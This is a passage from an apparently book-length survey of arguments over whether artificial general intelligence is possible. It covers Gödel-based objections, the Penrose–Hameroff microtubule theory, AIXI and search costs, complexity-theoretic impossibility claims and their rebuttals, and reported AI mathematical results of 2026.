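Lucas and Penrose replied that mistakes like Frege's are correctable. An inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 1 equals 2, whereas people who find a contradiction give up one of the claims that led to it. Penrose said his argument concerned only what mathematicians accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. But a program can also withdraw a statement when it finds a contradiction, and being willing to correct mistakes doesn't guarantee that no contradictions remain. Alan Turing had said in 1947 that the theorems show a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, but that they don't limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

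Critics also objected that mathematicians may not know which formal system describes their own reasoning. If a brain's program consists of trillions of synaptic strengths, a person shown a printout of their own might not recognize it, let alone see that it was consistent. Penrose answered that a simpler description should be available. He argued that if learning and evolution produce mathematical ability by known procedures, someone could in principle run those procedures and list every belief they lead to. Language models are a partial test of this reply. Their developers know the training procedure and can inspect every parameter, but they can't tell whether everything a model would accept in mathematics is consistent.

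Penrose had another argument that doesn't require anyone to identify their own system. Suppose I am F. I trust my methods, so I believe F proves only truths and would still do so if I added "I am F" as an axiom. Then the enlarged system's Gödel sentence must be true. But I derived this using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, so the enlarged system can derive it too. Since no such system can prove its own Gödel sentence, I am not F.

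The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain that all of their own methods are sound runs into a contradiction even without assuming that they are a machine. In that case, the reasoner should give up the certainty. Penrose did not accept this, but his argument needs a reason to reject the assumption that the reasoner is a machine rather than the certainty.

Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind can ever solve. He favored the first, but his theorem doesn't rule out the second. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such proof is generally accepted the way Turing's proof about the halting problem is. His argument removes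 an objection to AI but doesn't show that anyone can build it.

### Quantum computing in microtubules

Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer could simulate, and known physics does not obviously include one. An ordinary computer, given enough time, can compute anything a quantum computer can. Penrose therefore looked for one in a theory that physicists don't yet have, which would combine quantum mechanics with gravity.

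In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. An outside disturbance makes the superposition collapse into one state or the other at random. Penrose proposed that a superposition also collapses by itself. An object's mass curves space and time around it, so an object in two places would curve them in two ways at once, which he thought was unstable. According to *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (Hameroff, 1998), the superposition of a one-kilogram cat would collapse in 10⁻³⁷ seconds, and that of an isolated atom only after a million years. Penrose thought that the outcome of such a collapse was neither random nor computable. The proposal depends on this non-computable outcome, since the quantum computing before the collapse is of the ordinary kind.

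Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometers wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, arranged in 13 columns. He proposed that each tubulin molecule can switch between two states, like a bit in a computer, and can also be in a superposition of both. Many of these molecules would compute together until their combined mass triggered a collapse, and the result would influence when the neuron fires. The superpositions would have to last between 10 and 500 milliseconds to fit the timing of brain activity.

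Microtubules would also greatly increase the brain's estimated speed, even without any new physics. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, assumed a billion tubulins per neuron, each switching ten million times a second. With 100 billion neurons, this gives:

10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ switches per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 10²⁷ operations per second

That is ten million times Leitl's estimate, and about a million times the capacity of one of the largest AI data centers of late 2026. Such estimates vary widely. In a Digital Podcast interview, *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, Hameroff assumed only 100 million tubulins per neuron and gave a figure of 10²⁶. The physicist Jack Tuszyński, who has worked with him, arrived at 10²⁸ (Tuszynski 2006).

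The calculation counts parts and assumes that every change in every part is a useful operation, the mistake Carlsmith illustrated with the V100 chip. It also conflicts with the brain's energy supply unless the switching is extraordinarily efficient. If each switch erased one bit, Landauer's principle implies that 10²⁷ switches per second would need at least three million watts, but the brain runs on about 20.

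### How long the quantum states would last

Superpositions are fragile. When a stray molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, the molecule's path afterward depends on where the object was, and the superposition is lost to the surroundings. Physicists call this decoherence. Engineers often cool quantum computers to near absolute zero to slow it down, whereas the brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions.

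In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly a quantum superposition in the brain would end. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. A collision involving any one of them would end the superposition, and Tegmark found that this would happen in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that travels along the tube. If the kink were in two places at once, the pull of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take at least a hundredth of a second, a hundred billion times longer than the microtubule superposition would last.

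Hameroff and Tuszyński replied with the physicist Scott Hagan in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, published in 2002. They agreed that whole neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions, but objected that nobody had proposed Tegmark's version of the microtubule theory. In their version, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes, and the position of each atomic nucleus differs between the shapes by only about the width of a nucleus. Tegmark had assumed a separation of at least 24 nanometers, about ten million times more. Using the smaller distance and changing some of the electrical part of the calculation, they estimated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They then supposed that a gel forms around the microtubules and shields them, which raised the estimate to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

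| Superposition | Calculated by | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Charge kink in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Tubulin in two shapes, shielded by gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| What the theory needs | Hameroff | 10⁻² to 5 × 10⁻¹ |

Most of the increase comes from the smaller separation, which creates another difficulty. The surroundings disturb the superposition less because the two shapes are almost identical, but the shapes can't carry information unless neighboring tubulins respond differently to each. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had replaced changes of shape with the direction of each tubulin's electric charge.

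Hagan and colleagues also noticed that, by Tegmark's formula, superpositions would decay faster as the temperature fell toward absolute zero, contrary to what happens in laboratories. The later *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this criticism considers the wrong temperature range, because a formula can fail near absolute zero and still work for a warm brain.

Experiments have since given the theory some indirect support. In 2024 Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anesthesia, but the drug could work in many ways that don't involve quantum mechanics. The same year, Babcock and colleagues reported that molecules in microtubules can absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect, even at room temperature.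 The effect is extremely brief, and nobody has shown that neurons use it to compute.

Donadi and colleagues tested the collapse idea in a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. In 2021 they reported no sign of the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce. Penrose's own version doesn't necessarily produce this radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out. None of these experiments tested whether a collapse has a non-computable outcome, which is the part of the theory that would separate brains from computers.

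### What this would mean for machines

Goertzel considered a weaker version of Penrose's claim on the AGI list in November 2002. He had been explaining Marcus Hutter's work on an ideal agent called AIXI, which suggests that a computer with unlimited time and memory could in principle be intelligent. Goertzel pointed out that this doesn't refute Penrose, because general intelligence might take more time and memory than the real universe provides, except on machines that exploit quantum gravity. He strongly doubted this and thought Penrose had given no convincing evidence for it, but he knew of no mathematical way to rule it out.

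This version doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. Quantum computers already have a similar advantage at a few tasks, such as factoring large numbers, where the best known methods for ordinary computers take impossibly long. The abilities of ordinary computers can help show whether thinking is such a task. Each difficult mental task they can perform with a practical amount of computing leaves fewer abilities that might require exotic hardware.

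Even the strongest form of Penrose's theory would limit only computers, not all machines. If microtubules exploit a non-computable process, an engineer could try to build something that exploits it too. Hameroff had imagined something similar before he worked with Penrose. According to Singularity Weblog, his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended by describing large arrays of microtubules that could hold a person's downloaded consciousness. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* accepts Penrose's argument against computers and explores non-computable designs for AGI.

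### Recent claims that AGI is impossible

Several recent authors have argued for a similar limit without appealing to quantum gravity. Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown capabilities. They claim to prove that no algorithm can show a capability not already present in it. On their account, an algorithm can only recombine the capabilities it has, so it can never be truly creative.

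The conclusion follows only if parts that lack a capability can never produce it in combination, which is false. A NAND gate is a tiny circuit that outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. No single NAND gate can add, but nine, suitably wired, can add three binary digits. With enough gates and memory, an engineer can build a universal computer. Similarly, a brain can prove a theorem even though no single neuron can.

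Mappouras and Rossides could answer that addition was present in the nine gates all along, because the wiring determines what they do. But in this sense an algorithm already contains everything it will ever do with a given input, including any discoveries it makes, so the claim becomes true by definition and no longer limits what AI can discover. It would also apply to people if physical laws determine what their brains do. Exempting people would require showing that brains do something non-computable, which is the question at issue.

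Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, gives Kruskal's tree theorem as an example of a theorem that mathematicians can prove but computers supposedly never will. It implies that in any infinite sequence of finite trees (branching diagrams without loops), some earlier tree fits inside a later one. Kirkpatrick argues that computers use a logic called second-order arithmetic, which is too weak to prove the theorem, while mathematicians can switch to a stronger one such as set theory.

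This argument has two mistakes. Some weak parts of second-order arithmetic can't prove Kruskal's theorem, but the full system can. More importantly, a computer's circuits don't determine which axioms its programs can use. Kirkpatrick grants that a computer can check a proof in set theory. A program can therefore generate every possible string of symbols in order of length and check each one until it finds a proof of Kruskal's theorem. This would be hopelessly slow, but the claim was that no computer could do it, however powerful.

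Kirkpatrick also contrasts programs, which can get stuck in infinite loops, with programmers, who notice the loops and fix them. But Turing's theorem only rules out a program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and people can't do that either. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will stop until someone settles the conjecture.

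The article's biological evidence is stronger, but it concerns how much computation a neuron does. Kirkpatrick describes ion channels that move around and cluster in a neuron's membrane, and changes in gene activity that help store memories. Neither shows that a neuron does anything non-computable.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that engineers would have to model the human brain to build an AGI, and that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to predict its behavior well enough. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this thesis against the reply that brains are physical, and that computers can simulate anything physical. That reply assumes that every physical process is computable, which nobody has proved.

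But engineers may not need to model a brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current kinds of mathematics can't model one, and that they demand a perfection people don't have. A self-driving car needs to be about as safe as a human driver, and nobody requires a mathematical proof that a human driver will never crash. Landgrebe and Smith also treated mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and thought no adequate training sample could exist. Language models have since learned to converse well from samples of text, without a model of anyone's brain.

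### What AI proofs show about insight

In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described simple programs that behave in surprisingly complicated ways. He thought these programs gave reason to doubt any claim that human thinking is beyond computers, but he expected full evidence to come only gradually, as practical systems reproduced more and more of that thinking.

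Some of the most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Many results in computer science had relied on this hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input. The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum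 Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee's one complaint about credit, given by Douglas, Gross and colleagues in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), was that the proof did not properly acknowledge the earlier human work it relied on.

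These results count heavily against Kirkpatrick's view that creating new algorithms is at least partly beyond any computing device. They also weaken the intuition that made Penrose's conclusion attractive, that finding a deep proof takes a kind of insight that computation can't supply. The AI systems run on ordinary chips, and they can find ideas that experts had missed for decades, whether or not they understand mathematics as people do.

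But no number of such proofs could refute Penrose's logical argument. Every theorem that Lean accepts follows from its axioms and rules, so a computer could prove it without contradicting Gödel's theorem. Penrose's argument is about a Gödel sentence, which Lean's rules cannot prove. A mathematician who trusts Lean can make that sentence provable by adding an axiom that Lean's rules are consistent. A program can add the same axiom, and if the mathematician then trusts the larger system, the program can repeat the step. For Penrose to be right, people must at some point be able to tell reliably which systems to trust in a way that no program could.

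## Universal computers and the limits of time and memory

Penrose held that no possible computer could match the human mind. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram went to the opposite extreme and argued that a human brain, a turbulent fluid and a very simple program all perform equally sophisticated computations. In that sense, machines already match the brain. Goertzel thought this was probably true but of little use to someone building a mind, because the claim ignores how much time and memory a computation takes.

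### Wolfram's principle

Wolfram studied cellular automata, programs that repeatedly recolor a row of black and white cells. In the simplest kind, a cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 110:

- a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black;
- a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black;
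- every other cell stays the same.

If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 110 starts from a single black cell and gives the rows 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Many of the 256 rules soon just repeat, but Rule 110 produces a mixture of order and disorder, in which small structures move across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, proved that with a suitable starting row these collisions can carry out any computation, which makes Rule 110 a universal computer.

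Wolfram concluded that universal computers must be common in nature, since a rule as simple as Rule 110 is enough to make one. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" correspond to computations of equivalent sophistication. Under this principle, the threshold for that sophistication is so low that a brain and Rule 110 are both above it.

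Wolfram also argued that if a process does computing as sophisticated as our own, we have to trace its steps to find out what it will do. He called this computational irreducibility. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict an eclipse a thousand years ahead without working through every day in between. Rule 110 shows why his claim is plausible. Its starting row can encode any program, so a shortcut that worked for every starting row would predict what any program does without running it. Computer scientists proved in 1965 that some computations can't be shortened by much. But that doesn't make every case irreducible, since a row of white cells under Rule 110 stays white forever.

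Wolfram acknowledged in 2017 that the principle might not be true. It is also hard to test. In the book, he wrote that almost any statement mathematicians could readily investigate by traditional proof would be "largely irrelevant" to the true principle. If someone disproved a precise version, he could therefore reply that it was the wrong one.

Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, objected that a universal computer needs a program. For Rule 110, this means a carefully designed starting row, perhaps thousands of cells long, which nature is unlikely to supply by chance. Wolfram thought, as he had written in the book, that even a simple start would often generate, somewhere in the later pattern, blocks matching essentially every possible starting row. Foundalis put the chance of this at practically zero. In one step, he wrongly assumes that a machine with a fixed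 amount of memory can do every computation that eventually stops. Such a machine can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula. But he was right that Cook's proof shows only what Rule 110 can do when someone programs it.

Kurzweil made a related criticism in his 2002 review of the book. He granted that the patterns were complex, but argued that they stay at about the same level of complexity however long the program runs, and never develop into anything like an insect or a piece of music. He thought higher levels required something more, such as evolution.

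### What Goertzel thought the principle left out

On the AGI list, a member named Ed summarized the principle in three claims: all systems in nature follow computable rules; systems that reach the upper limit of complexity, which he identified with Turing's halting problem, are all equivalent; and almost every system that is not obviously weak reaches that limit. Ed found the implications "rather startling" for anyone trying to build a mind out of algorithms on silicon. He also took from the book that traditional mathematics can't capture the richness of the world, so researchers should experiment with simple programs instead.

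Goertzel replied, "Probably ... but so what?" Universal computers can all eventually run the same programs, but they differ completely in what they can compute within a fixed amount of time and memory. He thought real-world intelligence was entirely about computing within such limits. He called the principle "essentially vacuous" for AGI because it doesn't cover how long computations take on different systems.

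Cook's original method of programming Rule 110, for example, was so indirect that the number of steps could grow exponentially with the length of the computation being imitated. If each extra step doubled the work, imitating a 100-step computation would take about 10³⁰ steps. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a far more efficient method. Rule 110 was universal under both methods, so its universality alone did not show how fast it could compute.

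Goertzel agreed with Ed that building an AGI and experimenting with it was a valid approach, since he was doing it himself. He shared some of Wolfram's doubts about whether mathematics could handle such complex systems, though he still spent long flights trying to work out a theory that would. He did not expect to learn much about AGI from simple automata, because the patterns they compute easily differ from those that a complex system with many parts computes easily. Irreducibility did not worry him, because an AGI designer needs to understand how certain systems behave in certain environments, not to have a method that works for every complex system.

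He also thought it very unlikely that Wolfram was seriously working on AGI. But by Wolfram's later account, the principle changed his mind about how to build AI. He had imagined intelligence as a higher level of computation that he didn't know how to reach. If no higher level exists, ordinary programming should be enough, and this persuaded him to start Wolfram|Alpha, a system that answers questions typed in everyday language. He couldn't predict from the principle, though, how much work the program would take or how fast it would run.

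### Serial and parallel machines

The Extropians had a similar argument about the brain's parallel design. Billions of neurons work at the same time, while a simple processor takes one step after another. Steve Nichols, a subscriber, suggested in January 2002 that a serial machine might simulate a brain without being qualitatively the same, and might be too slow to do it in real time.

Rogers replied that serial and parallel processing are algorithmically equivalent. At best, n processors finish a job n times as fast as one, except on a tiny set of problems where the details of real hardware give a slightly larger speedup. Parallel machines are also worse at some jobs, because their parts have to coordinate. He asked Nichols for an example of an algorithm that is qualitatively different on a parallel machine. No such algorithm exists, because a serial machine can always imitate a parallel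 one by doing each part's work in turn.

Nichols could still be right about speed. Suppose 100 billion neurons each update once a millisecond, and simulating each update takes one operation. A serial processor that performs a billion operations per second would need 100 seconds to simulate each millisecond of brain activity, making it 100,000 times slower than the brain.

Rogers also argued that the mind is a finite state machine, meaning one with a limited number of possible states. An ordinary computer with enough memory can imitate any such machine. He wrote that mathematical tests can detect a finite state machine with high probability, and that the human mind had never failed to test positive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any finite record of behavior fits some finite state machine, even if only one that stores the record and plays it back. No amount of testing could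 therefore show that the mind is not a finite state machine. A better reason to believe Rogers's conclusion is that a brain is a finite physical object with limited energy and space.

Computer scientists have a standard for when two kinds of machine count as equivalent, which *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) attributes to Peter van Emde Boas, who called it the Invariance Thesis. A type of computer is reasonable if a Turing machine, the simple universal computer of Turing's proofs, can imitate it with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory. A polynomial slowdown means that n steps become at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

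This standard is generous. If a billion steps become a billion squared, a computer that performs a billion steps per second will need 32 years instead of one second. Theorists accept such differences because they want results that hold for every reasonable computer, but the differences matter a great deal in practice.

### AIXI and unlimited computing

In November 2002, Goertzel told the AGI list that there is a "general problem of intelligence", but solving it takes infinite computing resources. Rogers asked what infinite resources had to do with it. In reply, Goertzel cited Hutter's AIXI.

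The first step is to define intelligence as maximizing some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. The quantity could be money, points in a game, or how well the agent achieves complex goals, which was Goertzel's own definition. Hutter calls it reward. AIXI then chooses each action as follows:

1. It records everything it has observed and done so far.
2. It considers every program that could have produced those observations in response to those actions. Each program is a theory of how the environment works.
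3. It gives shorter programs more weight. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight.
4. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each theory, averages the results by weight, and takes the first action of the best course.

Suppose AIXI earns a point for pressing whichever of two buttons is about to light up, and so far the lights have gone left, right, left, right. One program that fits this record alternates forever. Another alternates for the first four lights and then always lights the right button. The second program is longer because it needs extra instructions, so AIXI gives it less weight and presses the left button.

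No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some of them never finish. Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those in advance. Hutter therefore devised AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and keeps those for which it can find a formal proof that they never overestimate the reward they will earn. Before each action, it runs each remaining program for at most *t* steps and follows the one with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, AIXItl could end up following a useless program that always gave an enormous estimate.

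Goertzel described a simpler system along the same lines. It would store its complete internal state and everything it had sensed, search all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected value given that evidence, and install that program to run the system. He explained that AIXItl would provably be as intelligent as any other program within its length limit, apart from constant factors. He added that these constants could be very large, because they include the computation needed to try every other program before finding the best one.

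### The cost of trying every program

Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, less than a text message. Suppose one of the largest AI data centers of late 2026, at about 10²¹ operations per second, could test a program with a single operation:

| Length of program | Number of possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
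| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | A millionth of a second |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40 years |
| 150 bits | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1,000 bits | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁷² years |

Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster can search programs only ten bits longer in the same time. Wolfram has found useful programs by this kind of search, including the simplest axiom system for logic, which took about 100,000 cases. He mentions other searches through trillions of cases. But a trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a search of that size covers only the programs that are 40 bits long.

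Developers of language models search a far larger space without trying everything in it. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 5 × 10¹² bits, and the number of ways to set that many bits has 1.6 trillion digits. Training took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because backpropagation uses each error to improve the parameters. This method finds a good program, but unlike AIXItl's exhaustive search, it doesn't guarantee the best one of that size.

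### Whether AGI is only a problem of efficiency

Goertzel concluded that if intelligence means maximizing some function of a system's behavior, whatever that function is, creating AGI is basically a problem of time and memory. AIXI provides a method for any such definition, and only its time and memory requirements prevent us from using it. Goertzel had made the same point informally in a 1993 book, and credited the mathematician Ray Solomonoff with an earlier proof of one version.

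A problem of efficiency can still be hard. Opening a safe is one, because a burglar with unlimited time can try every combination. Goertzel also conceded that his conclusion leaves room for Penrose's exotic hardware. But Hutter's work does show that a computer with unlimited resources could approach everything in the definition.

Critics can therefore dispute the definition. Goertzel said his argument would not apply to someone whose idea of intelligence has nothing to do with maximizing behavior. A philosopher might say, for example, that a system must understand what it is doing to be intelligent, and that an enormous table of questions and answers understands nothing even if its replies are perfect.

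Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, has a different objection. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, a machine that tries every program because it has unlimited time isn't intelligent. Wang and Goertzel agree that engineers have to get good behavior out of limited hardware. They disagree about whether Hutter solved the problem of intelligence except for the amount of computation required, or left out an essential part of the problem by assuming unlimited resources.

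Rogers liked Hutter's work but told the list that it depended on unstated assumptions he knew should be different. He wouldn't say which ones, and Goertzel answered that the topic wasn't very interesting to discuss in that case.

### Is learning human behavior intractable?

If the difficulty of AGI lies in efficiency, someone might try to prove that no efficient method exists. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved this for machine learning. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so unlike Penrose they think a computer could have a human mind in principle. But they claim that nobody can produce such a computer in practice by training it on data.

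The argument depends on the difference between checking an answer and finding it. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but solving one may take much longer. Problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time belong to a class called NP, and those it can also solve in polynomial time belong to P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method of solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

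Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI under ideal conditions. She can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has as many examples as she wants, free of errors and bias, of situations and what people did in them. She must find a program within a set length limit that responds as a person might.

Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than choosing at random. If 5 of 100 possible responses to a situation are humanlike, choosing at random succeeds 5 percent of the time. The program's margin over that rate can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. For a situation that takes 1,000 bits to describe, a margin of one in a thousand could be enough, which would mean succeeding 5.1 percent of the time. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time.

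To prove that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be NP-hard. A computer receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the computer has to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist. So her method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

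Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and call existing systems "decoys". Researchers have since used the argument to warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia starts with examples of human behavior, but the proof needs her method to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behavior well but fail on the artificial examples. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

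Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics of the proof would not change if we replaced "human behavior" with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, although computers have done this well since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

A logic problem called 3-SAT illustrates the mistake. The task is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can be true together, where each condition joins up to three simple statements with "or". The problem is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition in the list involves only two statements. To show that a particular case is hard, we have to examine that case, and van Rooij and colleagues did not examine the structure of human behavior.

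That structure can make learning easier. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can use such regularities, as image recognition programs do when they treat nearby parts of a picture as belonging together. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved there is no method good enough for AGI, not that such a method exists.

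He also considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, so some of their behavior might be as hard to learn as any function. For instance, someone could encrypt messages with a secret key of random digits, and no method could learn to predict the output without seeing the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to predict it would not make an AI less humanlike. A successful repair would need behavior that is both hard to learn and important for intelligence.

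Language models are further evidence against the theorem's broad interpretation. They learn from one kind of human behavior, what people wrote in particular contexts, and predict the next token from roughly 100,000 possibilities far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such performance will not scale up to a whole mind. NP-hardness concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the situation, so success at one size can't refute it. But NP-hardness alone also doesn't determine the size at which learning becomes impractical. A forecast about the next few decades needs that size, which the theorem wouldn't provide even if its proof had no gap.

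### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every answer to a 3-SAT problem with n statements means checking up to 2ⁿ combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, held that no method could avoid exponential growth. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, though very slowly, the algorithm eventually becomes faster than any exponential method.

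With 1,000 statements there are 10³⁰¹ combinations, the same as the number of 1,000-bit programs. Taken literally, Aaronson's formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for the new algorithm, while an older method that takes about 1.307ⁿ steps needs only 10¹¹⁶. The new algorithm becomes faster at a little over a million statements, when both are hopelessly slow. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper on its own refutation states that the result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice.

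The refutation matters more for other proofs. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. Many proved that if the hypothesis is true, no method can solve some other problem faster than a certain speed. Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about NP-hardness, and whether NP-hard problems are intractable depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Aaronson noticed that an answer was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October, "surely not for lack of trying". The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but much slower than polynomial, so 3-SAT still counts as intractable if P and NP differ. The algorithm does weaken the common explanation that NP-hard problems take exponential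 time, which NP-hardness alone never implied.

The new algorithm doesn't speed up AIXItl's search either. A computer can quickly check whether a short program reproduces some data within a million steps, so finding such a program is a problem in NP, and we can rewrite it as 3-SAT. But the rewritten problem has to describe the whole run, which takes more than a million statements, and the number of steps the new algorithm would need has over 100,000 digits. Trying all 10³⁰¹ programs would be much faster. A practical polynomial method for 3-SAT, by contrast, could find short programs that fit the data without trying them all. It would also remove the basis for calling Dr. Ingenia's task intractable.

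Gödel's theorem and the universality of Rule 110 concern what a computer can do with unlimited time, so faster algorithms don't affect them. Faster algorithms can undermine a claim of irreducibility, though, when people infer it from the failure to find a shortcut. Computer scientists had looked for faster ways to solve 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and for half a century many believed that the time had to grow essentially as n², where n is the length of the list. In October 2026 Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, published a method that takes n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps.

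## Whether people could understand anything a superior mind understands

A person with a rulebook, enough paper and unlimited time can run any program, so they could work step by step through the thoughts of a mind far greater than a human one. In October 2002 the Extropians debated whether the person could also understand those thoughts.

Lee Corbin started the argument in *Universality of Human Intelligence* (2002), where he called a being "universally intelligent" if it could understand anything, given enough time. He conjectured that most people reach this level at around 14 or 16, when they learn to condense their earlier thinking into sentences and build on those. For example, a student who has worked out why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees can use the fact to study other shapes without repeating the reasoning. People in the thread called this chunking, or treating a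 complicated pattern as one unit.

Corbin compared his conjecture to the Church–Turing thesis. People have looked in vain for a procedure that computes something a Turing machine can't, and he suspected that a search for ideas forever beyond human reach would fail in the same way. But the thesis has better support, because logicians proposed several precise definitions of computing and proved that they all cover the same problems. Nobody in the thread had a precise definition of understanding, so no similar proof was possible.

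Corbin soon added the conditions that the person never dies, stays healthy and has unlimited pencils and paper, and he limited the claim to what some finite mind could understand. Under these conditions, he held that no alien or superintelligence is smarter than people "except for time and speed".

### A dog with a billion years

Leitl said that a dog absolutely would not invent quantum physics, even given a billion years, and neither would a monkey. This example shows that time is not enough without the right kind of mind. Corbin could agree, because dogs can't condense their thinking into sentences and so fall below his threshold. But the example doesn't show whether there is another threshold above people.

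Leitl also pointed out that human brains have barely changed in 50,000 years, and that most recent progress has happened outside people's heads. He meant this to show that human brains are nothing special, but it also supports Corbin's argument, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could learn quantum physics once a few people had worked it out and written it down.

### Simulating a mind and understanding it

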